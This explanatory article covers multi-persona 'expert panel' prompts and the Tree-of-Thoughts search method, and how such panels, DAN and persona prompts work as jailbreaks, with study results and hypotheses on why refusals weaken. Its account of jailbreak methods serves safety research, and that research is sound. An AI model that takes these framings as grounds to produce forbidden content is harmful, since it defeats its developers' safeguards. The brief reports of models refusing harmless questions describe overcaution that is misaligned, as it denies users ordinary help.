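# Multi-persona debate prompts and "Tree-of-Thoughts" jailbreaks of language models

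## What is a multi-persona debate prompt, and where does it come from?

A multi-persona debate prompt asks a chatbot to write a discussion among several people, usually experts, who work on a question step by step until they agree on an answer. One language model writes all the parts. The best-known version appeared in May 2023 as a way to get better answers to puzzles. Many users call it "Tree of Thoughts", after a research method published a few days earlier. People also use the format to try to get answers that the model would refuse to give if asked directly.

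### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is therefore the product p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). The text used at each step is called the context, and it includes the user's message and the model's reply so far. The process only adds tokens, so if a model writes "that was wrong" and starts over, the mistake stays in the context.

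*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes the two stages in which developers build a chat model. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to continue documents of every kind, including books, news articles, code and forum threads. To predict this material well, it needs some representation of the people in it. The essay gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A plausible continuation has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The essay uses "persona" for the characters that a model has learned to write in this way. In discussions of prompting, the word usually means, more narrowly, a character, profession or identity that a prompt tells the model to speak as.

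A pre-trained model will already continue a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", much as it would continue a story. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model's parameters to make helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses from the Assistant more likely and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. When a user then asks for something that the developer's rules forbid, the most likely continuation is a refusal, a message that declines the request.

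A refusal of this kind is a learned tendency, and post-training can produce it without deleting the underlying knowledge. Marks and colleagues point to evidence that a model's internal features represent much the same concepts before and after post-training. This fits their view that post-training mostly selects and refines one character out of many, though they are unsure how complete that account is. *The Assistant Axis* also concludes that post-training steers a model toward a particular region of possible personas, but holds it there only loosely. If that's right, whether a model refuses a forbidden question depends a good deal on which character it is writing at the time.

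Training is only one safeguard. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) lists two others: system prompts, which are standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation, and guardrails, which are separate filters that block unwanted outputs. A jailbreak is an input written to get past such safeguards, so that a safety-trained model gives content it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks are strings of characters with no natural meaning, while others, including all those discussed below, are in ordinary readable language.

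### Tree of Thoughts, the search method

Multi-persona prompts did not start out as jailbreaks, and the best-known one is named after a method that uses no personas. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses problems that are hard to solve by writing from left to right, because an early choice can ruin everything after it. Its clearest example is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach 24, using each number exactly once.

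The numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined to make 24, for example as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). If a model begins its answer with "4 + 9", it is left with 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, so the attempt has failed after three symbols. This happens even with chain-of-thought prompting, a common technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. When Yao and colleagues looked at where such chains went wrong, about 60% were already unsolvable after the first step.

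Their remedy was to let a conventional computer program manage the search and to call the model for small pieces of it. A "thought" is one intermediate step, here a single equation, and a "state" is the original problem plus the thoughts so far. For the Game of 24 the procedure runs as follows:

1. The program gives the model the four numbers and asks for possible next equations. Among the proposals might be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
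2. For each proposal, the program asks the model in a separate call whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. The model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program asks three times for each proposal, since single answers are noisy.
3. The program keeps the five most promising states and drops the others. With accurate ratings, 4 + 9 disappears here.
4. The same cycle starts again from the states that remain. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. One more round gives 4 × 6 = 24.

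Three rounds are always enough, because each equation replaces two numbers with one. In the paper's notation, a generator G proposes up to k continuations of a state s, an evaluator V gives each resulting state a value, and the search keeps the b states with the highest values. This is breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that advances all remaining branches together. The method is new in using a language model both to propose continuations and to judge which are worth pursuing, where earlier systems used hand-written rules or separately trained evaluators.

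Yao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, then the strongest model available, on 100 relatively hard puzzles from an online collection.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one state per round | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five states per round | 74% |

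The winning method did more work, generating about 5,500 tokens per puzzle at a cost of $0.74, but the search itself also seems to have helped. Generating 100 independent chains of thought took slightly more tokens, about 6,700, and solved only 49% of puzzles, even when a puzzle counted as solved if any one of the 100 was right.

A second experiment, on small crosswords, tested the effect of backtracking. Here the program used depth-first search, which follows one promising line until it looks hopeless and then returns to an earlier state to try another. The full method filled in 60% of the words correctly, compared with 20% when the program couldn't go back. The test used only 20 crosswords, but the drop is large. The model's ratings were also far from perfect. It sometimes declared a correct word impossible because the word was rare or obsolete, and the program then abandoned a branch that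 led to the solution.

The quality of the proposals also limits what a search can find. When the weaker GPT-3.5 both proposed and rated the steps, success on the Game of 24 fell to 19%. GPT-4 proposals with GPT-3.5 ratings reached 64%, while GPT-3.5 proposals with GPT-4 ratings reached 31%, so good proposals mattered more than good ratings for this puzzle. The method added little on tasks that GPT-4 already handled well. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, it scored 90%, against 86% for chain of thought.

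Two days before Yao and colleagues released their paper, a researcher named Long put out a similar proposal. In Long's version, according to the online guide *Tree of Thoughts (ToT)*, a controller trained by reinforcement learning decides when to backtrack. Work on the search method continues. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026), a system for running and optimizing this family of methods, still uses the Game of 24 as its illustration.

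### Three experts in one prompt

All of this requires someone to write and run a program. On 22 May 2023, five days after the Yao paper, the developer Dave Hulbert published a version that anyone could paste into a chat window. In *Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning*, Hulbert (2023) observed that much of the appeal of chain-of-thought prompting was that it fit in a single sentence, and wondered whether a tree-like prompt could too.

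His prompt is six lines long. It asks the model to imagine three different experts answering a question. Each expert writes down one step of thinking and shares it with the group, then they all move on to the next step. Any expert who realizes they are wrong leaves. The prompt ends with the question.

Hulbert's test question was about where a ball ends up. Bob carries a cup from the living room to the kitchen, puts a ball in it, carries it to the bedroom, and turns the cup upside down. He then takes the cup to the garden, leaves it there, and goes to the garage. The ball is in the bedroom, where it fell out, but ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 answered on several attempts that it was in the garden. An instruction to think carefully and explain the answer did not help. In the fifth step of its reply, the model wrote that the ball would have fallen out of the upturned cup, but it still concluded that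 the ball was in the garden.

With the three-expert prompt, the same model wrote a short conversation in which the experts first guessed three different rooms, the living room, the kitchen and the bedroom. The first expert then reasoned that the cup had gone to the bedroom with the ball inside, and the second conceded a mistake. These two then described the next moves, with the cup turning over in the bedroom and Bob carrying it out to the garden. The third expert concluded that the ball must have dropped out in the bedroom. The first admitted being wrong, the second agreed, and after a few more lines of agreement all three settled on the bedroom.

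The prompt partly resembles the search method. There are several candidate answers at the start, the text contains criticism of earlier steps, and weak ideas are supposed to drop out. But no program outside the conversation rates the steps, stores the alternatives, or removes a bad branch. The model writes each expert's line as a continuation of the earlier ones, so the first two experts' opening guesses are already in the context when it writes the third's. The rule about leaving is also only a request, and in Hulbert's transcript, two experts admitted mistakes but neither left.

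Hulbert noted that the approach had not been tested extensively and that the Tree of Thoughts framework has more components than his prompt represents. His evidence comes from one question, which is too little to show whether the format improves answers in general. He also offered a possible explanation for why it works that has little to do with search. He compared the prompt's structure to decision-making in an organization, where people with different views talk until they reach a consensus.

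Hulbert soon had variants of his prompt. In one, the model picks experts suited to the question, has them score each other's steps from 1 to 5, and finishes with a summary that gives the consensus or a best guess. This restores a rating step, though the same model still writes the scores in the same text as the steps. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), a study of how well AI systems answer university course questions, used a version in which an expert who finds an error acknowledges it and starts a new line of thought, and the discussion continues until the experts agree. The requirement to agree, which was only implicit in Hulbert's first prompt, is now a standard part of the format.

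### What "Tree of Thoughts" can refer to

The prompt borrowed both its name and its idea from the Tree-of-Thoughts method, and the research literature has not distinguished the two. *HiGPT* (2024), a paper on language models for graph data, lists Hulbert's wording under the label "ToT", next to PanelGPT, a similar prompt that asks for a panel discussion. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* also calls its three-expert prompt "tree-of-thought". *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025), which tested ways to classify transcripts of patients' speech, asked a model to reason as three simulated experts and described this as a tree of depth 2 and breadth 3. It tried both anonymous experts and experts with named specialties, such as a speech-language pathologist.

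This loose usage makes cited results ambiguous. The 74% on the Game of 24 belongs to a search program that calls a model many times per puzzle. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates roughly 70 visited states per puzzle with four calls each, or about 280 calls, while Hulbert's prompt uses one. Evidence for the search method is therefore not evidence for the prompt, and a study that reports a score for "Tree of Thoughts" may have measured either.

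Tree of Attacks with Pruning is another source of confusion in the jailbreak literature. Mehrotra and colleagues introduced it as an automated method for red-teaming, or probing a model for weaknesses. Its tree is the attacker's search for a working prompt, and the target model need not play several personas.

### One model writing every voice, or several models talking

A panel of experts inside one prompt also closely resembles multi-agent debate, and the transcripts can be hard to tell apart. But a multi-agent debate transcript comes from separate calls to a model that exchange messages, while the panel's comes from a single prompt.

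*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example of the multi-agent kind. Several copies of a model first answer a question independently. Over several rounds, the program then copies the other agents' answers into each agent's context and asks for an updated response. Most of the experiments used three agents and two rounds. In one example, two agents calculate the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225 and the other 595, which is correct. After reading each other's solutions, the first agent changed its answer to 560 and the second kept its answer. After another exchange, both answered 595.

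The initial disagreement in that example comes from two calculations that had no access to each other. In a single prompt, the model writes the disagreement as part of a scene, and each new line depends on all the lines before it. With separate calls, an operator can also give each agent its own system prompt, use a different model for one of them, or inspect a message before passing it on. Someone who types a three-expert prompt into a chatbot gets one continuous reply.

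*Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) developed the single-model approach more fully than Hulbert had. In its method, Solo Performance Prompting, one model generates the entire exchange. The model first lists the participants that a task calls for, which for a question about a pop singer's second album might include a fan of that singer. The participants offer what they know, and then a leading persona, named "AI Assistant", drafts an answer, collects their criticism and revises until everyone is satisfied. In a table comparing their method with earlier ones, Wang and colleagues mark the Yao version of Tree of Thoughts as having no multiple personas, which confirms that the experts were added later.

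Researchers who study simulated opinion now treat these arrangements as separate experimental conditions. *More Is Not More* (2026), for example, distinguishes a single call from a discussion among five agents, each with its own persona in its own system prompt. The distinction also matters for safety, because a finding about how debating agents handle a harmful request may not hold for one model that writes the whole debate.

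Since 2023, some models have begun to produce something like a debate without a prompt that asks for one. These are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before the answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning of two such models with the output of ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems. Another language model labelled passages that contained self-posed questions and answers, changes of perspective, or attempts to reconcile conflicting views. After an adjustment for length, question-and-answer sequences were about 35 percentage points more common in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same base, and shifts of perspective were about 21 points more common. In one chemistry problem, R1's reasoning contained repeated objections to its own earlier assumptions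 about the compounds, while V3's output went directly to a wrong answer.

Nobody had asked for this style. Conversational habits of this kind also increased when Kim and colleagues trained small models, even when the rewards were only for correct, properly formatted answers. Whether these passages contain distinct "voices" is open to interpretation, because there are no named speakers and a model assigned the labels (though they agreed fairly well with a human rater's). Still, a user who writes a three-expert prompt today may be asking a reasoning model for an explicit version of something it already partly does.

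### What the misuse consists of

A user can misuse the format by keeping its structure but asking the panel something the assistant would refuse, then requesting whatever answer the experts agree on. On the surface, the user is now requesting a dialogue in which characters give the answer.

The model writes every expert's lines, so if any of them contain forbidden content, the model has produced that content and the prompt has worked as a jailbreak. The prompt fails if the model declines to write the discussion or writes one in which the experts decline. The format alone doesn't show that a prompt is an attack, since people have used nearly identical instructions for engineering exams and for screening patients' speech.

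## How does it relate to role-play and persona jailbreaks?

When Hulbert published his three-expert prompt in May 2023, ChatGPT users had already spent months asking the model to play characters that never refuse. Later prompts that ask a panel of experts for forbidden content also get the model to write as someone other than its usual assistant. The two formats differ in how many characters speak, whether any of them can object, and why they are supposed to be willing to answer.

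### A character without rules

The best-known role-play jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which tells the model to answer as a fictional AI system that has no rules and never refuses. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped those with similar wording. The group containing the original DAN prompt and its close variants was the earliest and spread the most widely. Its first prompt appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and the group stopped spreading after October of that year.

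Shen and colleagues tested such prompts by combining five from each of the 11 largest groups with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. With the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average attack success rate was 68.5%, compared with 41.0% for the same questions without a jailbreak. The rate without a jailbreak was so high because the 13 areas include political lobbying and legal and financial advice, and the model usually answered those questions anyway. For questions about illegal activity, the jailbreak prompts raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

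Playing a character sometimes made the model refuse requests it would otherwise have fulfilled. GPT-3.5 wrote political campaign emails when asked directly, but it declined when given one of the jailbreak prompts because the character it was playing had an unrelated purpose. For political lobbying as a whole, the jailbreak prompts lowered the success rate from 96.7% to 89.6%.

These numbers are for a model from early 2023. With the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate was only 10.3%. Prompts that had stopped working also made the new version refuse harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is. Shen and colleagues therefore suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. Rewording the prompts restored part of their effect, so the safeguard probably detected particular texts rather than role-play in general. Such a safeguard would do little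 against a panel-of-experts prompt, which uses different words.

*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested which parts of a DAN-style prompt make it effective. The study took one very effective prompt with a fictional AI character and changed it piece by piece, testing each version on requests for misinformation. Renaming the character made little difference. Removing the description of the character as amoral cut the success rate by almost half, and so did separately removing the demand that it never refuse. The test covered only one prompt and one kind of request, but it suggests that the role alone contributed less than the description and instructions attached to it. An ordinary expert-panel prompt contains neither element.

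### Two answers, or two characters who disagree

Some versions of DAN ask for two answers to each question, one from the normal assistant and one from the unrestricted character. The model can then refuse in the first answer and comply in the second. The two voices don't interact, and the second answer need not mention the first.

In another group of prompts, which Shen and colleagues call "Opposite", the first character gives a normal response and the second always opposes it. This is closer to a debate, because the second character has to react to the first. An automated rating tool classed more than 13% of the responses to these prompts as toxic, compared with 0.01% for the basic DAN group. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to instructions that make the second character disparage the model's normal reply.

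Still, two opposed characters differ from a panel because the second character's position is fixed in advance, the first has no chance to respond, and they have no question to resolve.

Replies with more than one voice are also harder to score, because a two-answer reply can contain both a refusal and the refused content. A test that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would count it as a refusal, but someone reading the whole reply would count it as a successful attack. The same can happen with a panel if one expert declines and another answers.

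### Personas with a profession or a history

Another kind of prompt gives the model a persona who would plausibly know the answer, such as a member of a relevant profession, and relies on the model to stay in character. It does not claim that the rules are gone.

Persona modulation is an early automated version of the persona jailbreak, in which a language model writes a persona prompt to suit the topic. In *Jailbreaking Language Models at Scale via Persona Modulation* (2023), Shah and colleagues reported high success rates against GPT-4 and found that the prompts also worked on Claude 2 and Vicuna, all models from 2023. A later team tried to reproduce the method and found that the model consistently flagged the prompts as violations, so it may no longer work as well.

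*Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues, 2023) used much more detailed characters. Its current version, which covers models deployed from 2023 to 2025, reports obtaining prohibited information for 38 of 40 questions from GPT-3.5-turbo, 39 from GPT-4o-mini, and all 40 from Gemini-1.5-flash and GPT-4.1-mini. The counts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini are generous because they include any question for which at least one of up to 20 attempts succeeded.

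Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, used an automated search to evolve personas that made refusals less likely. On a standard set of harmful requests, the best personas cut refusals by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024, from about 99% to about 1%. Harmful answers stayed at 4% to 5%, so in most cases the models stopped declining openly but avoided the harmful content in some other way. Refusal rates alone would therefore greatly overstate how well the personas worked on their own. The personas did make several other attacks more successful when combined with them.

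A persona can make a model refuse more or less often, and the effect depends largely on the persona. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) describes a "Safety Monitor" persona that raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. Bland personas had mixed effects in the tests by Collu and colleagues. GPT-3.5-turbo refused 39 of their 40 questions with no persona and 35 when it spoke as "James Smith", a persona defined only by that common name. Gemini-1.5-flash's refusals fell further, from 40 to 26.

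### The formats side by side

The table compares the basic form of each format. Real prompts often combine several of them.

| Format | Voices | Can a voice object? | What the persona claims | Turns | Where forbidden content would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single unrestricted character | One | No, the prompt forbids refusal | Freedom from rules | Usually one, sometimes with reminders to stay in character | In the character's answer |
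| One normal and one unrestricted answer | Two, without interaction | The normal assistant can refuse | Freedom from rules, for the second voice | One | In the second answer |
| Two characters with opposed views | Two | The second must contradict the first | A contrary attitude | One | In the second character's reply |
| Professional persona suited to the request | One | Nothing in the format provides for it | Expertise | One or several | In the professional's answer |
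| Task divided among roles | Two or more | Usually not, since each role only supplies a part | Competence in one part | One or several | Across the parts, and complete only when someone joins them |
| Panel of experts | Usually three or more | Yes, criticism is part of the format | Expertise | Usually one | In any expert's lines or in the agreed answer |

The panel's personas make claims closest to those of the single professional. Neither prompt has to mention rules or restrictions, so both are hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Shen and colleagues found this problem even with cruder prompts. When they mapped their collection by meaning, most jailbreak prompts lay close to harmless ones about games, players and stories, many of which also asked ChatGPT to play a character. They concluded that a detector based on meaning would have trouble separating the two.

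A panel also spreads its content more widely than most of the other formats. With a single character, a reviewer can judge whether one answer breaks the rules, but a panel's reply may contain a harmful remark halfway through and a harmless final summary, or several remarks that are harmful only in combination. Dividing a task among roles also spreads the content, but it separates the pieces by design, while panelists usually work on the same question and build on each other's steps.

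### Where a panel fits in a taxonomy of jailbreaks

Researchers have sorted jailbreaks into categories several times, and the placement of a panel depends on what the categories are for. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, combined earlier classifications into one with seven families, each based on how a prompt gets around safeguards:

- impersonation and fictional scenarios
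- privilege escalation, in which the prompt claims a special mode or special permission
- persuasion
- cognitive overload, in which complexity draws attention away from the harmful part
- encoding and obfuscation, which disguise the text itself
- conflicting goals
- data poisoning, which here means filling the conversation with misleading examples or gradually escalating requests

A panel-of-experts prompt fits most easily in the first family, which includes role play, where the model acts as a specific kind of person, and fictional framing, which places the request inside a story or imagined scene. The panel prompt uses both, since it assigns characters and sets up a meeting between them.

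A multi-persona debate prompt also has features of other jailbreak families, such as persuasion. Giarrusso and colleagues include appeals to authority in that family, including the use of domain experts to make an unsafe request look legitimate. In an ordinary appeal to authority, the user tells the model that an expert approves of the request, whereas in a panel the model writes the experts itself, and their credentials become part of the characters it has to portray.

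The step-by-step structure of these prompts overlaps with cognitive overload attacks, some of which turn a request into a multi-step problem or break it into fragments that the model later recombines. A prompt can do the same by having each panelist contribute a step and then asking for a joint answer. The structure also weakly resembles gradual escalation, in which a user starts with innocent messages and slowly introduces harmful elements. A discussion among experts can also move from general to specific, but the model usually writes the whole discussion in one reply, so the user doesn't send a series of messages.

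None of the descriptions of the seven families includes a technique in which several voices criticize each other and reach agreement. A panel prompt can still be classified, because Giarrusso and colleagues allowed a conversation to have more than one label and gave most conversations several. They treat DAN as a combination of fictional framing and conflicting goals. A panel prompt would get "role play" and any other labels that applied to it.

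Yu and colleagues sorted 448 prompts from online forums and websites into five categories. In 218 prompts, the model had to simulate another AI system or an altered version of itself, and another 141 were role-play with characters or imagined situations. Their examples of imagined situations include a dialogue between film characters planning a crime, so a conversation among several characters was already a form of role-play in this scheme, although film characters need not correct each other or settle on an answer.

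The success rates in these studies are weak evidence of how a panel would perform. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, and counted every reply that was not an outright denial as a success. By that measure, role-play succeeded 24% of the time, simulated AI systems 27%, and combinations of categories 29%. These differences are small compared with the variation within each category.

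Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attack a single small model, Minerva-7B, in two-hour sessions, mostly in Italian. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 of the 1,364 conversations and succeeded in 15.1% of them, compared with 6.4% when students used no technique. DAN succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations. The students chose their own methods and often mixed them, so a higher success rate for one family of techniques doesn't show that those techniques caused it.

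### The same wrappers on differently trained models

A jailbreak's success also depends on how developers trained the model. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) examines this for fine-tuning, additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning can make a model easier to jailbreak even when the training data is harmless.

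Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on school mathematics, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice, using six training methods. They then tested the models with harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and put each request inside the same five simple wrappers. The wrappers were a one-sentence role-play instruction, a version of DAN that asks for two answers, a cooperative opening, the format of an encyclopedia article, and a translation step.

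The table gives the average success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024. Each figure covers all five wrappers and several amounts of training.

| Training method | How it works | After mathematics | After the other three subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates example answers | 8.5% | 11.9–12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | Imitates answers, but some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behavior so that the model ties it to such requests | 10.1% | 11.2–12.4% |
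| Direct preference optimization | Learns to prefer one answer over another | 9.1% | 10.9–12.3% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Adds a label, such as "safe", to each training prompt | 9.5% | 10.8–12.3% |
| Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) | Combines imitation with preferences | 6.8% | 11.5–11.9% |
| KL-regularized fine-tuning | Penalizes departures from the original model's behavior | 11.5% | 11.0–12.0% |

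Most of these differences are small. The 95% confidence intervals are ±1.0 to ±1.9 percentage points, and the intervals for all six methods overlap outside mathematics. ORPO does look better after mathematics training.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also conclude that supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization leave models more vulnerable than the alternatives. Their averages for mathematics don't show this, since both methods did better than three of the other four. Averaging may hide part of the effect. In the separate results for DAN, the methods were similar after a little training but diverged after more. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization ended up the most vulnerable, and ORPO the least.

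The averages show that the five short, well-known wrappers, taken together, usually failed against this model, even after fine-tuning. Because the averages combine all five, they can't show whether role-play works better than DAN or an encyclopedia article. The rates can't be compared with the much higher ones for GPT-3.5 in 2023, because the questions, wrappers and scoring were all different.

The study also tested whether fine-tuning changes the model's own persona. After large amounts of mathematics training, models trained by plain imitation agreed more often with statements typical of manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic people. KL-regularized models showed almost no such change, yet jailbreaks succeeded against them most often on average after mathematics training. A model can therefore keep a stable persona by this measure and still be comparatively easy to jailbreak with simple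 wrappers.

### Is the debate prompt a distinct class of attack?

The argument for treating panel prompts as a separate class is that a single character has no colleagues to criticize or agree with. The panel prompt also lacks the features that make DAN easy to recognize, such as a ban on refusals or an AI system without rules, so a person who looks only for those features could overlook a panel.

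Small changes can turn a panel prompt into a related type of prompt. If only one expert remains, it is a professional persona. If the experts each supply a part and ignore what the others say, it is a task divided among roles. If they talk but don't have to agree, it is a scripted dialogue, which Yu and colleagues already treat as role-play. The requirement to agree is the most unusual element, but in a single prompt it is an instruction about how the scene should end, and the model is still writing lines for characters, as it does with DAN.

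Mutual criticism is a more substantial difference, and it could strengthen or weaken the attack. An expert who points out a mistake may improve a harmful answer. But an expert can also say that the group shouldn't answer at all, which DAN prompts are written to prevent. Given how much the ban on refusals mattered in the test by Yu and colleagues, a panel that allows objections might be a weaker attack than a DAN prompt.

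The panel deserves its own category only if the additional voices change the results, which its structure alone can't show. A fair test would keep the requests and the claimed expertise the same while varying the number of experts, whether they may criticize each other, and whether they must reach agreement. If one expert did as well as three, the panel would just be a longer form of role-play. *Objective Matters* doesn't test this, since none of its five wrappers is a panel, and a success rate for impersonation as a whole doesn't distinguish prompts with one expert from prompts with several. On the evidence from these studies, the debate prompt is best described as a form of role-play that also appeals to authority and splits a task into parts.

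## Why might splitting a request among several voices weaken a refusal?

Nobody has a settled explanation of why jailbreaks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) called the reasons "insufficiently understood", and the most detailed experiments concern role-play in general, not panels. Four explanations could apply to a panel of experts:

- The instruction to play the parts competes with the training to refuse.
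- The model treats forbidden content as the words of a character, who may not share the assistant's habit of refusing.
- Each expert's lines become context for the next expert's, so a partial answer makes further answers more likely.
- Experts discussing their field resemble professionals doing legitimate work.

More than one of these explanations could apply to the same prompt, but they lead to different predictions, and studies of models' internals can help tell them apart.

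### Playing a part against refusing

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a jailbreak sets them against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way.

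Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 by changing individual instructions. One attack told the model to open its reply with a phrase of eager agreement, and it stopped working when they replaced that phrase with a neutral greeting. Another attack set style rules that excluded the wording of ordinary refusals. When they reversed those rules, the model gave no forbidden content for any request in the test set. Both controls kept an extra instruction in the prompt, so the difference came from what the instruction asked for.

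Wei and colleagues explain DAN in the same way, since it contains many instructions about playing the character and tells the model to begin its replies with the character's name. A panel prompt also contains many instructions, and a flat refusal would leave the task undone. But the conflict is milder, because the model can follow the format and still refuse by writing three experts who consider the request and decline it. DAN forbids the character to refuse, and Yu and colleagues found in their test that this ban was an important part of DAN's effect.

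The other weakness is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits. GPT-4 had apparently learned to read it during pre-training and answered some encoded requests it would have refused in English.

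A panel discussion in plain English is much less unusual. Pre-training data almost certainly includes plays, interviews and minutes of meetings, while safety training may consist mostly of exchanges between one user and one assistant. If so, the model has seen many conversations among several speakers, but relatively few of them in safety training. Developers publish too little about their data to confirm this, and the popularity of role-play jailbreaks since 2023 has given them good reason to add multi-speaker prompts to safety training.

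*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combinations of techniques. It hypothesizes that a model may resist several techniques individually but fail when they are combined, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training. A panel prompt is one such combination, since it uses role-play, expert authority and a division into steps.

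Wei and colleagues did not expect larger models to solve either problem. The conflict between objectives comes from what training rewards, and a more capable model may understand more kinds of input that its safety training never covered.

### Words that belong to a character

The second explanation follows from the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training mostly selects one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model can write. If refusing is a habit of that character, the model may not keep it when writing another character's lines. A panel could strengthen the effect because the Assistant never speaks and no single expert has to give the whole answer.

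This explanation predicts that refusals depend on the character's traits, and that adding a persona to a prompt has a clear effect of its own. Not every character would weaken refusals. A conscientious doctor or lawyer in a realistic scene would sometimes decline to help, and a model that writes such people well should make them decline. The "Safety Monitor" persona described earlier raised refusals considerably.

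The evidence for that is mixed even with DAN-style prompts. Yu and colleagues found that the description of the character's morals mattered a great deal and its name hardly at all. A typical panel prompt identifies each expert only by a profession or a number, leaving the model to fill in their morals.

### Each voice as context for the next

The third explanation rests on the product rule for the probability of a text. For a prompt x and a reply y, it reads

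p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is all the reply's tokens before it, and ∏ is the product over all positions. The same rule applies to whole speeches in a panel. If the first expert's speech is v₁, the second's v₂ and the third's v₃, the probability of the discussion is p(v₁ | x) × p(v₂ | x, v₁) × p(v₃ | x, v₁, v₂).

An early partial answer therefore affects every later speaker. In most documents, when one participant has begun an explanation and the format calls for another step, the next participant adds to it rather than suddenly refusing. Wei and colleagues argue that in ordinary replies, too, pre-training favors continuing a response that has begun over abruptly reversing it. Their experiments with the opening phrase support this, but the user dictated the opening in those experiments, whereas in a panel the model writes the first expert's lines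 itself.

The same rule makes an early refusal more influential. If the first expert says the group shouldn't help, it is a natural continuation for the second to agree.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a lone expert declines 70% of the time. In a panel of three, the first expert also declines 70% of the time, and each later expert declines 90% of the time if the previous one declined and 20% of the time if the previous one answered. All three then decline in about 57% of discussions (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9), so some forbidden content appears in the other 43%, compared with 30% for the lone expert. Yet the last expert declines about 68% of the time, almost as often as the lone expert. Scoring only the group's final answer would therefore miss most of the difference that scoring the whole discussion would reveal.

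In this example, the dependence between speakers makes an answer less likely. If the three experts decided independently, at least one would answer in 66% of the discussions. But if the second expert often answered even after a refusal, for example, the dependence could make an answer more likely. The formula is true of every reply a language model writes, so it is not enough to tell whether a panel weakens a refusal. That depends on the conditional probabilities, which an experiment would have to measure.

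But later speakers don't always follow the first. In Hulbert's puzzle about a ball, the panel recovered from two wrong opening guesses, so a model can change its answer within one reply, at least on that kind of question.

### Talk that resembles professional work

Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Into the Gray Zone* that a model can't refuse all specialist conversation without failing many people who have legitimate reasons to ask. Security researchers need to discuss vulnerabilities, pharmacologists refer to controlled substances, and biosecurity experts need the literature on pathogens.

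Developers also cannot easily solve this by removing the knowledge, because a model has to understand a subject to recognize a harmful request about it. The model therefore has to infer the user's purpose from context. Hung and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate technical fluency with good intentions from academic writing and from later training that rewarded helpful answers to sophisticated questions.

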